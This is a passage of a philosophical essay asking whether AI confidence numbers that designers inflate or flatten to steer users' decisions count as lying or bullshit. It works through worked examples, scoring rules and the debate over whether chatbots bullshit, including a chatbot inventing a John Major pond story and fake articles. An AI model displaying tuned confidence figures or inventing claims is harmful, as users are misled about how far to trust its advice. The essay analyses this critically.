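The extension is useful because the definition as it stands would make all promises, commands and metaphors bullshit, when many of them are respectable even though nobody is meant to believe them. Easwaran argues that each kind of speech has its own aim, and its own attitude that makes it sincere. A warning aims to make people take care, and it is sincere if the speaker thinks there is a danger. For decades, a Californian law led restaurants, petrol stations and even Disneyland to put up signs saying that the premises contained chemicals known to cause cancer. A business that puts up such a sign only to comply with the law, without caring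 whether customers take care, has issued a bullshit warning. Someone who clicks "Yes" on a software licence she hasn't read has made a bullshit promise of the second kind, since she intends neither to keep its terms nor to break them. So before applying Easwaran's test to a number on a screen, one has to decide whether the number is a statement, a piece of advice or something else.

### Caring about the truth and handling it badly

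Johnson (2010), in *Bullshit Advertising*, concludes that indifference to truth can't be the essence of bullshit, because many teachers have read essays they would call bullshit by students who hoped to be right. The student wants a good grade and expects to get one only if what she writes is true or could pass as true. Her fault is that she didn't take the trouble to do better when she could have. Johnson makes a similar point about people who campaign to have "intelligent design" taught in schools as an equal competitor to evolutionary theory. Many of them sincerely believe what they say, but they care more about protecting a religious view than about finding out where the evidence leads.

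Johnson's definition has four conditions:

- The person asserts something, openly or by implication.
- Either in asserting it or earlier, in coming to believe it, she lets a competing interest override or replace any impartial interest in what is true.
- She has no good excuse for this.
- If she asserts it openly, she doesn't believe it is false.

The first condition is broad enough to include advertisements, which often imply more than they say. The last distinguishes bullshit from lies. A car salesman who claims to have the best deals in town is lying if he thinks the claim is false, and bullshitting if he has no idea whether it is true.

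The condition about excuses is unusual because it means that whether a person is bullshitting can depend on how good her reasons were. Militants kidnapped two Fox News journalists in Gaza in 2006 and released them only after they declared, at gunpoint, that they had converted to Islam. Johnson imagines the gunmen instead ordering them to say that a verse of the Koran is true when they have no idea what it says. The journalists would be putting survival ahead of truth, but nobody would accuse them of bullshitting.

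Johnson writes "competing" rather than "different" because many honest people have other motives. Game-show contestants try to give true answers to win the prize money, and a scientist may publish sound research to become famous. Johnson argues that wanting the truth as a means to something else shows enough respect for it, provided that the other interest doesn't interfere.

It is less clear when one interest competes with another. Johnson says that the Fourth of July orator's wish to look patriotic competes with truth because a *policy* of saying whatever looks patriotic won't always coincide with saying what is true. The same holds for a policy of doing whatever brings fame, yet Johnson clears the famous scientist because the scientist in fact followed the rules of good research. The definition works better if we apply the scientist's standard to everyone and ask whether the other interest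 actually displaced the concern for truth on this occasion, or would have if the two had conflicted.

On Briciu's account, a speaker bullshits when she is careless about the evidence for what she communicates, whatever her motives. His first examples are people who care about the truth but ignore evidence. One makes claims that contradict expert consensus because he has a gut feeling that they are true. Another, borrowed from Stokke, is Lisa, who is planning a fishing trip with friends. She knows nothing about the lake, but when a friend says she hopes the fishing is good there, Lisa gets carried away and says it is outstanding.

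Briciu then distinguishes indifference from carelessness. Someone who doesn't care whether she passes on a virus is indifferent, while someone who cares very much but forgets to take precautions is careless. Indifference is an attitude, but carelessness is a failure to do something one ought to have done, whatever one's attitude. This lets him include the mother who reads about vaccines on the internet, decides against them, and sincerely tells people that they cause autism. He can also include the philosopher Michael Wreen's example of an inventor who tours the country promoting a system for beating casinos. The inventor has studied the system for years and believes it is flawless, but it is full of silly mistakes.

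The care a speaker must take depends on the subject and the setting. A report in a reliable newspaper is enough evidence to repeat that two parties are quarrelling, but not to judge a scientific hypothesis. Briciu rejects the linguist Marta Dynel's proposal that each speaker decides for herself what counts as adequate evidence. If Dynel were right, the mother and the inventor would have taken enough care, since both are satisfied with their evidence.

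Briciu's opponents raise the case of Stella, a teacher who believes on faith that God created the species but knows that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. When asked in private what she thinks, she says, "God created the species." She knows she lacks adequate evidence, but she seems sincere. Briciu replies that in private people hear her as professing her faith, which requires no evidence. If she said the same thing in a biology seminar, most people would call it bullshit. The reply is plausible, but it means that whether she is bullshitting depends on what kind of statement her listeners think she is making.

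Cova gives a more damaging example. John trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. In one version, he hears that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in another, that it doesn't work. He takes equal care in both, but only the first claim sounds like bullshit. Cova uses the example against definitions of bullshit based on faults in how a person came to a belief. One is the philosopher Victor Moberger's, which says that a bullshitter lacks conscientiousness about truth. The example also works against Briciu. He could insist that a documentary is never good enough evidence for a medical claim, but then most people are bullshitting whenever they mention a scientific fact. Briciu half accepts this, since he thinks that everyone produces bullshit from time to time.

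Cohen distinguishes between a text and its author. A charge of indifference to truth is made against a person. A mother who repeats a false story about vaccines has passed on some bullshit, but she isn't necessarily bullshitting. Briciu's examples of sincere believers give good reason to call what they say bullshit, but weaker reason to say that they are bullshitting.

### Bullshit that keeps to the truth

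Carson challenged Frankfurt's definition with examples of people who are careful to say nothing false. Cova quotes his example of a politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support it. When asked whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who back *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that then protected abortion rights, she says that there are many things to consider, that the Court is a venerable institution, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. Her answer sounds like bullshit, even though she makes sure every sentence is true because she would hate to be caught in a falsehood on television.

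Under the 2017 definition, she is bullshitting, because she speaks as though she were answering the question about judges but doesn't care whether she answers it. She probably also qualifies under Easwaran's account, since getting viewers to believe that the Court is venerable is hardly her main aim. She doesn't qualify under the 2025 counterfactual test, because her choice of words depends on what she believes. If she believed one of her remarks to be false, she would replace it with a safer one. Briciu denies that she is bullshitting and regards evasion as a separate way of misleading people, though he admits that he has no decisive argument for this.

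Cova's own examples show that people can take account of the truth when they bullshit. A comedian who once waited tables in France mocks a dish called "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", which is fish and potatoes. The name is bullshit, but it is true, and not by luck. Whoever wrote the menu would never have given that name to venison with green vegetables, and an experienced diner can work out from it what will arrive on the plate. Similarly, a student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet at a professor's laboratory writes on her résumé that she was "responsible for data management, integration and integrity" there. Like the menu writer, she has chosen her words so that nobody can accuse her of lying.

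Frankfurt could try to save his definition by saying that the menu writer cares about truth only because customers who ordered fish and got venison would complain, and not for its own sake. Cova rejects this because it would make bullshitters of too many honest people. An exam candidate who gives correct answers may care more about her grade than about the subject. A scientist may want a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth. He knows he can't win one with a false theory, so he checks his evidence scrupulously and corrects his mistakes. It would be very odd to say he is bullshitting whenever he presents his results. Most lies would also count as bullshit, since few liars care about truth or falsehood for its own sake.

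So a speaker can want the truth only as a means and still not be bullshitting, as Johnson also thinks. But the menu writer wants it as a means too. One difference between him and the scientist is how much truth each needs. The scientist can't get his prize unless his theory is right. The menu writer needs only enough accuracy to avoid complaints, and beyond that he is free to impress. For a designer who wants users to decide well, the question is how accurate the displayed number has to be for her plan to work.

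Cova concludes that bullshit shouldn't be defined by the process that produces it. On his account, a claim is bullshit when it looks interesting at first but turns out, on closer inspection, to be much less so. This definition fits the menu and the résumé, but it concerns what was said rather than the speaker. We can see that the dish is fish and potatoes without knowing whether the menu writer was indifferent to anything. Cova's examples are good evidence that people use the word "bullshit" for more than indifference, but they don't show that indifference is harmless or that it is the same fault as lying.

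Zubia Landa argues that speakers normally take on some responsibility to their listeners for what they say, which pushes them to care about truth. In her view, a liar has to accept this responsibility, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Bullshitters get away with this when other people tolerate it, which depends on the context, the wording and the speaker's social position. This may explain why diners laugh at a pompous menu but would be furious if the fish turned out to be venison. Doctors would presumably tolerate less from a medical display than diners do from a menu, since doctors expect someone to take responsibility for the number.

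The table lists the five main tests as questions about a speaker. "Yes" means she is bullshitting by that test, whether or not she is also lying.

| Test | What to ask | Louise | Politician | Menu writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stokke and Fallis, 2017 | Is she unconcerned whether her evidence supports or contradicts her answer? | No | Yes | No |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2025 | Would she say it for the same reasons whether or not she believed it? | Yes | No | No |
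| Easwaran | Is being believed not her main aim, or does she have no view on whether it is true? | No | Probably | Yes, if the main aim is to impress |
| Johnson | Has another interest displaced her impartial interest in truth, without excuse and without an open lie? | No | Unclear | No |
| Briciu | Has she been careless about her evidence? | No | No | No |

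## Is a tuned confidence number indifferent to accuracy?

A confidence number can lead users to good decisions without being very accurate, as a made-up example shows.

A calibrated AI's internal estimate is 55%, 70% or 90%, each equally often. Its user gets 65% of cases right on her own, whatever the AI's estimate. She follows the recommendation when the screen shows at least 80% and otherwise relies on her own judgment. Rule A shows her the estimates as they are. Rule B raises them, and rule C shows only a low number or a high one. Rule D shows 95% every time, because its designer wants people to use the system as much as possible.

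| Rule | Shown for 55% | Shown for 70% | Shown for 90% | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, truthful | 55% | 70% | 90% | 73.3% |
| B, stretched | 60% | 82% | 95% | 75.0% |
| C, two-valued | 50% | 95% | 95% | 75.0% |
| D, constant | 95% | 95% | 95% | 71.7% |

Under rule A, the user follows only the 90% recommendations, so the team is right (65 + 65 + 90) / 3 = 73.3% of the time. Under rules B and C, she also follows the 70% recommendations, which are five points more accurate than her own judgment, and the team is right 75% of the time. No rule can do better, because she follows the AI exactly when it is more reliable than she is. Under rule D, she follows every recommendation, even the 55% ones, so the team is no more accurate than the AI alone.

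The example depends on the user being equally good at every kind of case. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof that when two predictors are both calibrated, no fixed way of combining them, apart from trivial ones, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse of the two.

Tuning helps this user because her threshold is too high. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, work out when a rational user should accept a recommendation instead of solving the task herself. If a correct decision earns 1, she should accept when the confidence is at least

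a − λ / (1 + β)

where a is her own accuracy, λ is the cost of the effort of solving the task, and β is the penalty for a mistake. Effort can only push the threshold below her own accuracy, so a user who is right 65% of the time has no reason to hold out for 80%.

She may be misreading the number. A stated 80% feels like about 68% under the prospect-theory formula that Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, and 68% is close to the right threshold. A designer who believed this could correct for it by showing 63%, 82% and 97%, which would feel like 55%, 70% and 90%. The user would then follow the last two, and the team would again reach 75%. The displayed numbers are nearly the same as rule B's, but this designer chose them to give the user an accurate impression.

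### What the objective leaves out

A designer's *objective* is the quantity she tries to maximize, which for rules B and C is team accuracy. In the example, the displayed number affects team accuracy only by whether it reaches 80%. Rules B and C therefore produce the same team accuracy, and so does a *minimal rule* that shows 55%, 80% and 90%, changing only one number, by ten points. The objective gives no weight to how far a displayed number is from the estimate.

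The displayed numbers still depend on the estimates. To build rule B or C, a designer has to know which recommendations are estimated at 70% and which at 55%, because the rule must display the first group above the threshold and the second below it. If the estimate for a case fell from 70% to 55%, rule B's display would fall from 82% to 60%. In that sense, both rules track the truth as a means to good decisions.

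But they only need to track whether the AI is more likely to be right than the user, since nothing else matters for the decision. Rule B happens to preserve more because it is invertible. Rule C discards the difference between 70% and 90%, and the team does no worse. Rule D doesn't depend on the estimates at all. So a displayed number can vary closely with the estimate even though its designer doesn't care whether the two are equal.

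Bansal and colleagues noticed the same gap in one of their own measures, "empirical utility", which adds up the rewards a team actually earns. They point out that it doesn't distinguish a low-confidence recommendation from a high-confidence one if the user accepts both and both are right or both are wrong.

They also trained AI systems on a second measure, "expected utility", which scores each accepted recommendation in proportion to the system's confidence in the correct answer. This measure rewards exaggeration, although they write that it encourages calibrated beliefs. Suppose the system's estimate is 90%. If it reports 90%, its average confidence in the correct answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it reports 100%, the average is 0.90. Including the confidence number in the objective is therefore not enough to ensure that it rewards accuracy.

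One of their results shows how far accuracy can fall when it isn't the goal. They trained a simple linear model on a credit-risk dataset, first for accuracy and then for expected utility, and its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 48.2%. Expected utility rose slightly, from 0.487 to 0.500, but the rewards the team would actually have earned fell from 0.575 to 0.500. They had assumed a human who never errs but whose effort takes half a unit off the reward for each task. The team therefore earns exactly 0.500 if she does all the work herself, so the training had probably produced an AI whose advice she would never take.

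The objective in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* depends more on the accuracy of the displayed number than team accuracy does, because it scores the probability in the user's final answer as well as her choice. Suppose again that a user is 72% sure of her own answer and the AI's estimate is 80%. If showing her 83% is enough to make her adopt the advice, her expected loss falls from 0.59 to 0.50. Showing her 95% would also persuade her, but she would then give 95% as her own probability, and her expected loss would be 0.64, which is higher than if she had ignored the AI.

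How much an objective penalises exaggeration therefore depends on what people do with the number. If they only use it to choose between two options, any number on the right side of the threshold has the same effect. If they copy it into a forecast or a bet, the exaggeration makes their answers worse. The real participants in the Stanford experiments did something in between, so some inflation could help without anyone copying the inflated number.

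### Giving accuracy some weight

The *Brier score* is a standard way to reward accurate probabilities. It is the squared gap between the displayed number and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If the internal estimate is p and the screen shows q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the display matched the estimate. The second is the squared distance between the display and the estimate. If the estimate is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for showing 70% and 0.2725 for showing 95%. The difference, 0.0625, is 0.25 squared.

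The average penalty across the three kinds of case is 0.183 for rule A, 0.186 for the minimal rule, 0.189 for rule B, 0.205 for rule C and 0.258 for rule D. A screen that always showed 50% would have a penalty of 0.25, so by this measure rule D is worse than an uninformative display.

Suppose the designer maximises team accuracy minus w times the average Brier penalty, where w is the weight she gives to accurate numbers. If w is zero, rule B, rule C and the minimal rule tie. If w is even slightly above zero, the minimal rule beats the other two because it produces the same decisions with the least distortion. Compared with rule A, the minimal rule adds 0.0167 to team accuracy and 0.0033 to the Brier penalty, so once w passes 5 the designer does best to report truthfully, using rule A.

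These ranges match the attitudes to falsity that Frankfurt distinguishes in *On bullshit*. An ordinary liar is like a designer whose w is between 0 and 5, a bullshitter is like one whose w is zero, and Augustine's liar is like one whose w is negative. On this picture, the designer would be a bullshitter if she had no preference between a wrong number and a less wrong one that worked just as well, but showing a wrong number doesn't by itself make her one.

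A designer's choice of rule B is good evidence that she is indifferent to accuracy, with a w of zero, only if she knew that a more accurate display would work as well and had no other reason to reject it. She may not have thought of the minimal rule. Or she might have stretched all the numbers because real users have different thresholds, and stretching gets more of them to follow the good advice.

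It may seem odd that helping the user could ever conflict with accuracy, and in the standard theory it doesn't. A scoring rule is *proper* if, on average, nobody can get a better score than by reporting her real probability. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows how to build one from almost any decision. Let the user choose the best action for whatever probability she reads, and score the probability by the loss that follows. Write P for the real probability, Q for the displayed one, and L(P, a) for the expected loss from action a when P is correct. If a_P and a_Q are the best actions for the two probabilities, then

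L(P, a_Q) ≥ L(P, a_P)

because a_P is by definition the best action when P is correct. Displaying something other than P can't reduce her expected loss. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) adds the converse, that every proper scoring rule measures the payoff in some decision task. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the equivalence as well known and credits the statistician Leonard Savage, who published on it in 1971.

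The theorem assumes a user who responds optimally to probabilities. If the user in the example had a threshold of 65%, rule A would bring the team to 75%, and no tuning could improve on it. But rules B and C would also reach 75%, because they still put each recommendation on the right side of her threshold. Her payoff is a proper scoring rule but not a *strictly* proper one like the Brier score, under which the truth scores better than every alternative. A designer who counts only correct decisions therefore has no positive reason to prefer an accurate number, even when the user is perfectly rational.

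Another approach lets the designer pursue her own aim but limits the calibration error she may introduce. Feng and Tang (2025) study this approach in *Persuasive Calibration*, where the designer's interests may differ from the user's and the user takes every number at face value. When the designer's payoff depends only on the number shown and how the user responds to it, her best display overstates high probabilities, understates low ones, and is calibrated in between.

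Such a limit can reduce the distortion without ending the tuning. The minimal rule needs a budget of only 0.033, which is ten points on a third of the cases. Even with a budget of zero, the designer could show 80% for both the 70% and the 90% recommendations. Exactly 80% of those are right, so the display is perfectly calibrated. The user follows them all and reaches 75% accuracy, yet the average Brier penalty is 0.189, the same as rule B's. The designer meets a strict standard of accuracy while still choosing the number for its effect.

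### Applying the tests for bullshit

The verdicts in the table are based on the assumptions that a designer who displays a number is asserting that it is the system's own estimate, and that she hasn't told users about the rule. "Yes" means she is bullshitting. The last column is for the display of 63%, 82% and 97% that corrects for how people perceive probabilities.

| Test | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D | Corrected number |
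|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, *On bullshit* | Yes, about the exact figure | Yes, about the exact figure | Yes | No |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2017 definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2025 test | Yes for "at least 80%", no for "82%" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easwaran | No, a lie | No, a lie | Only if she never checked the estimates | Yes, if read literally |
| Johnson, *Bullshit Advertising* | No, a lie | No, a lie | Only if she never checked the estimates | No |
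| Briciu | No | No | Only if she never checked the estimates | No |
| Meibauer | Yes | Yes, except for 50% | Yes | No |
| Cova | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Much of the disagreement about rules B and C comes from different views of what the number is about. If users want to know how likely the recommendation is to be right, the designer gives them a figure without caring whether her evidence supports it. If they want to know whether to follow the recommendation, both rules give the right answer every time, and she has taken great care to ensure that. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an AI's probability as both a statement about the model and an intervention on the person who receives it. Designers of decision aids naturally think about the intervention, but users see a percentage and will normally take it as a statement about the recommendation.

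A scientist who wants a Nobel Prize also values truth only as a means, but he needs the theory he presents to his colleagues to be true. The designer presents a percentage, and her plan can work even if that percentage is inaccurate, as long as the AI does better than the user on this case.

The individual numbers in rule B also differ from one another. For a 70% recommendation, her plan requires the user to believe that the AI is at least 80% sure, which is false. This is much like Louise's claim about the rain in Chicago. Her plan doesn't need the 60% and the 95% to mislead anyone, because the true figures would have led to the same decisions. So Frankfurt's description best fits the numbers that don't change the user's decisions, where the designer could have told the truth without affecting her plan but didn't bother to.

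Read literally, the 2017 definition covers all these numbers, because the designer isn't concerned with whether her evidence supports or contradicts them. The generous reading that excluded Louise would also exclude the designer of rule D, who likewise wants people to accept one particular answer, 95%. That seems wrong, because nobody adjusts that number to the evidence, which is a reason to prefer the literal reading here.

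The 2025 test gives a strange result when applied to the exact figure of 82%. The figure counts as bullshit only if the designer would show it for the same reasons if she believed it. Under rule B she would never show 82% while believing it, because the stretched scale would turn an estimate of 82% into a higher number. The figure therefore doesn't count as bullshit, because the rule always exaggerates. It makes more sense to test the claim that the AI is at least 80% sure. The designer makes that claim to get the user to follow good advice, and she would make it for the same reason if it were true.

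Easwaran and Johnson both exclude from bullshit a plain assertion that the speaker believes is false and wants people to accept. Designers can't build rule B or C without comparing the estimates with the display, so they know the displayed numbers are wrong, and both philosophers would call them liars. But rule D requires no knowledge of the estimates. A designer who had only found that higher numbers increase use might have no idea whether 95% was accurate. She would then be bullshitting by either definition, unless she had one of the good excuses that Johnson allows.

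Briciu's test depends on the same fact. The designers of rules B and C handled their evidence carefully, even though they then display something else. If the designer of rule D never looked, she was careless in the ordinary sense.

The corrected number is honest by most of these tests, because its designer wants the user to end up with the right probability in mind. The exception is Easwaran's test, on which an honest speaker and a liar both want the audience to believe what they say. This designer displays 82% and hopes the user will take away 70%, so she doesn't want anyone to believe the displayed number, taken literally. That verdict seems harsh, and one could avoid it by holding that the number means whatever users predictably understand by it. But this defense depends heavily on the formula being right. Nizri and colleagues note that the amount of distortion varies with the task, the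 person and the culture, and a user who reads 82% as 82% will overrate the advice.

The linguist Jörg Meibauer keeps Frankfurt's two conditions and adds a third, that the bullshitter expresses more certainty than is adequate. This fits inflated confidence very well but understated confidence less well, as when rule C shows 50% for an estimate of 55%. Rule C's designer is as indifferent to the accuracy of the 50% as to that of the 95%, and it's hard to see why the direction of the error should decide whether she is bullshitting.

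Cova's definition concerns what the number is worth on closer inspection, so the designer's motives don't matter. On this definition, Rule D is the clearest case of bullshit. Its number looks like a separate judgment about each recommendation, but someone who checks a handful of screens will find 95% on all of them. Rule C's number loses some of its apparent value, since 95% means little more than "follow this one". From Rule B's numbers, a curious user can still learn which recommendations are better than others, and by how much if she knows the rule.

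### Whether the designer knows, and whether she tells

A designer can be indifferent to a number's accuracy and still know that it is wrong. In their Stanford paper, Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their altered advice as "explicitly uncalibrated", so they knew that the displayed confidence differed from the original. A designer who knows this and wants users to take the number for the system's real estimate is lying, whether or not the number is also bullshit.

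A designer can tune a number without that knowledge. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a display on its users and keeps the one that leads to the best decisions, without comparing it with the internal estimates. The designer would know that the chosen numbers work but have no view on whether they are accurate. She would be indifferent to their accuracy but not lying, unless the numbers were so extreme that she must have known they were wrong.

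The calibrated display that shows 80% for two different estimates is harder to classify. The designer knows that 80% is accurate for the group of recommendations marked that way, but it is ten points above or below the system's estimate for any particular one. If users take the number as a statement about the group, she isn't lying, though she has chosen to keep the system's estimate for each case from them.

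An outsider also can't learn much about a designer's motives from the size of the errors. Rule B has an expected calibration error of 0.073, while the Stanford team measured 0.074 for its *unaltered* advice and called it roughly calibrated. The cautious display that taught novices best in the white blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* wasn't tuned. The network was cautious because it was trained on people's probability judgments, which expressed a human level of certainty. A teacher who chose that display because it improves novices' calibration would be showing the same numbers for their effect.

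Frankfurt's bullshitter has to hide what she is up to, so it also matters whether a display rule depends on concealment. We can test this by supposing that users learn what the numbers really mean, as Li and Steyvers found people can with feedback. We also assume that the user in the example still wants a real probability of at least 80% before she follows the AI.

Under rule B, she learns that recommendations marked 82% are right 70% of the time and stops following them, so the team falls back to 73.3%, the same as with the truthful display. Under rule D, she learns that recommendations marked 95% are right about 72% of the time, so she ignores the AI completely and accuracy drops to 65%. Under rule C, she learns that recommendations marked 95% are right 80% of the time, which just reaches her threshold, so she keeps following them and the team stays at 75%.

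Rule C distorts the numbers more than rule B does, but only rule B depends on the user's ignorance. Rule C works by withholding information, so the user can no longer tell the 70% recommendations from the 90% ones. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*, in which the sender chooses what the receiver can learn and the receiver draws correct conclusions from it. Feng and Tang show that their problem reduces to Bayesian persuasion when the designer may not introduce any calibration error.

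The designer of rule C could therefore explain the rule on the screen, so that it would no longer be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. The rule would keep its benefit as long as users understood the explanation and didn't lose trust in the system. The designer could also replace the 95% with 80% without losing anything.

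## Do the arguments that language models bullshit apply to confidence numbers?

An outsider can at least ask what a designer aimed to achieve with a display rule, but the best-known argument that AI produces bullshit is about the machine itself. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, makes this argument about large language models, which write text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. If the argument also applies to confidence numbers, a tuned number could be bullshit whatever its designer intended.

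### The argument about ChatGPT

People usually call a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". The Glasgow philosophers prefer "bullshit", and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A liar needs a view about what is true.
2. Someone who hallucinates perceives things that aren't there, and may report them in good faith. A language model perceives nothing, and its false sentences come from the same process as its true ones.
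3. Developers design these models to produce convincing, human-sounding text. Many of the sentences are true, because what people write is true more often than chance, but that is a by-product.
4. Either a model has intentions or it doesn't. Without any, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they are the ones its design gives it, and the design aims at sounding human.
5. Either way the model produces text without concern for truth, which makes the text bullshit.

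The first half of step 4 covers too much. The paper excludes rocks, which also don't care about truth, because they don't produce text that looks like speech. But a digital thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, and its display of "21°C" looks very much like a statement. Hardly anyone would call that reading bullshit, because the manufacturer designed the thermometer to show the actual temperature. So the argument depends on step 3, the claim about what developers design the models to do.

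### Hard and soft bullshit

Frankfurt's bullshitter hides what he is up to, and a program without intentions can't do that. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish *hard bullshit*, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from *soft bullshit*, which lacks that intention and requires only indifference to truth. They count Fania Pascal's remark about the run-over dog as soft. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes up the same distinction and proposes a numerical index of a model's indifference to truth.

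They are sure that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit but less sure that it produces the hard kind. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay wants the teacher to think that an attentive author wrote it, so in that case the intention is the student's. They also suggest that the model might have something like an intention of its own. Its developers refined it by a process resembling artificial selection, and many philosophers think selection can give a thing a function and perhaps a kind of aim. If ChatGPT's function is to pass for an ordinary conversation partner, then it misleads people about what it is when it performs that function. In a recorded explanation, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries calls the soft kind "less malevolent". He doubts that models have intentions, but thinks it would be worse if they did, because they would then really intend to deceive us.

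In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) object to calling ChatGPT's output either hard or soft bullshit. They point out that hard bullshit requires an actual intention, and that being able to describe a program as if it had intentions doesn't give it any, which seems right. They also object that soft bullshit presupposes an agenda, which ChatGPT lacks. This objection is less convincing, because something with no agenda trivially has no intention to mislead people about its agenda.

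Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, finds a different gap in the argument. You can't be indifferent to the truth of what you say unless you say something, which normally takes intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher still accuses language models of bullshitting, but she drops the requirement of indifference. On her definition, a system engages in *mindless bullshitting* when it responds to a factual question with a claim it hasn't assessed for truth or falsity.

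In October 2023, for example, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an incident she had no reason to think had happened. It made up a story about a garden party in 1992 with laughing onlookers. In November it answered the same question by saying there was no record of any such event. Other users could still get the invented story, so the change may mean little, but it illustrates her point that a model could stop bullshitting if its developers made it check its claims. Even a poor check would be enough, because a model that relies on a bad source may say false things without bullshitting, just as a misinformed person may.

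### Blaming the designers

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had already argued in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023) that bullshit requires somebody's intent, but not necessarily the AI's. They say algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade people "without taking care to maximize the truth or logical consistency of their output." On this view, ChatGPT is working as designed when it gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion. The linguist Mark Liberman took a similar view in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post on the Glasgow paper, calling chatbot output "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

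Pantsar and Fabry object to blaming the developers because they want to understand the chatbot's mistakes, and the attitudes of people at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are a different matter. They add that there is no evidence that those people set out to deceive users about what the program is for. But Bergstrom and Ogbunu's argument requires only a lack of care about truth, not deception. Developers do take some care, since Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of the later training in which human feedback shapes the model's answers. Whether a chatbot's designers are bullshitting therefore depends on how much care is enough, which Bergstrom and Ogbunu don't say.

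With tuned confidence numbers, the question is about the designers from the start, so the argument doesn't have to shift to them. In the Stanford case, the designers published the formula they were trying to optimise.

### Useful answers

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that Hicks, Humphries and Slater condemn too much. In his talk slides, *Output first*, the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt illustrates their objection with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and gets five that don't exist. In the other, he asks Claude to review a draft paper, and it finds serious flaws he had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the review helpful, but if every output of a language model is soft bullshit, then the review is soft bullshit too.

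One reply is to accept this, since Frankfurt allowed that bullshit can be true, and the Glasgow philosophers say that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right. But this works only if the process behind the output is always the same, which Gunkel and Coghlan question. Models that developers have trained further for correctness seem to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

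Gunkel and Coghlan conclude that we should judge the output and ignore the process. Wyatt accordingly defines bullshit as an assertion that is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented list is bullshit and the review isn't. We could also separate the two by keeping Frankfurt's interest in process but examining the process more closely. By Fisher's test, a model bullshits when it generates a claim freely, but not when it checks the claim first. Wyatt allows that a more sophisticated process-based account might answer the objection.

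Confidence numbers give a reason to prefer the second approach. Suppose the internal estimate is 70%, the screen shows 82%, and the user rightly follows the advice. The 82% has furthered her inquiry into what to do, so on Wyatt's definition it isn't bullshit. The same would be true of any invented figure that led to the right decision, even one the designer picked at random. So we can't tell from whether a number helped the user whether anyone cared if it was accurate.

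The worry about condemning useful output is also smaller for confidence numbers. It is hard to tell which sentences of a chatbot's answer were influenced by training for correctness, but a display rule is a short formula, and anyone who has it can compare every displayed number with the estimate behind it.

### What carries over to a tuned number

In one respect, the accusation of bullshit is stronger against a tuned number than against a chatbot. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a site run by the publisher Springer Nature, compares calling a language model indifferent to truth with calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. A display rule is a mathematical function, so it can't be indifferent to anything, but its designer can be. Her system had already computed an estimate, and she replaced it with another figure. When a chatbot invents a journal article, there may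 be no better answer for its developers to suppress.

Frankfurt's concept of bullshit can also apply to a percentage. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that the concept doesn't fit a chatbot's "I'm sorry", because people don't expect apologies to track truth in the way that assertions do. But people do expect "87% likely to be correct" to track truth.

*Bullshit* is also less clearly the right accusation when the system has an estimate. In a footnote, Fisher imagines a model that assesses its claims and releases only the ones it judges false. She thinks this would be something like lying rather than bullshitting. A rule that stretches 70% to 82% isn't quite the same, since its designer picks 82% for its effect and not because it is wrong. But the system does assess the recommendation before the rule changes the result. The display that always shows 95% fits Fisher's definition of mindless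 bullshitting much better, because its number doesn't depend on any assessment.

In another respect the argument is weaker against tuned numbers, because the tuning objective depends on the correct answers. Basic language-model training rewards a program for predicting the next word that somebody wrote, whether or not the sentence was true. It would have produced the same model if the facts had been different but the text on the internet had been the same. The designers of the display rule, however, used the correct answers to the Stanford questions at every stage of the fitting, so different answers would generally have produced a different rule. Step 3 of the Glasgow argument therefore doesn't transfer as it stands.

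They used it to make the user's final answer true. Suppose a guide knows that the left-hand path is the safe one. To make sure the hikers take it, he tells them that someone saw a bear on the right, with no idea whether anyone did. His story is still bullshit, even though he cares a great deal whether they end up on the safe path. Bergstrom and Ogbunu's formula concerns the truth of an algorithm's output, and a display rule's output is the number, not the user's final answer.

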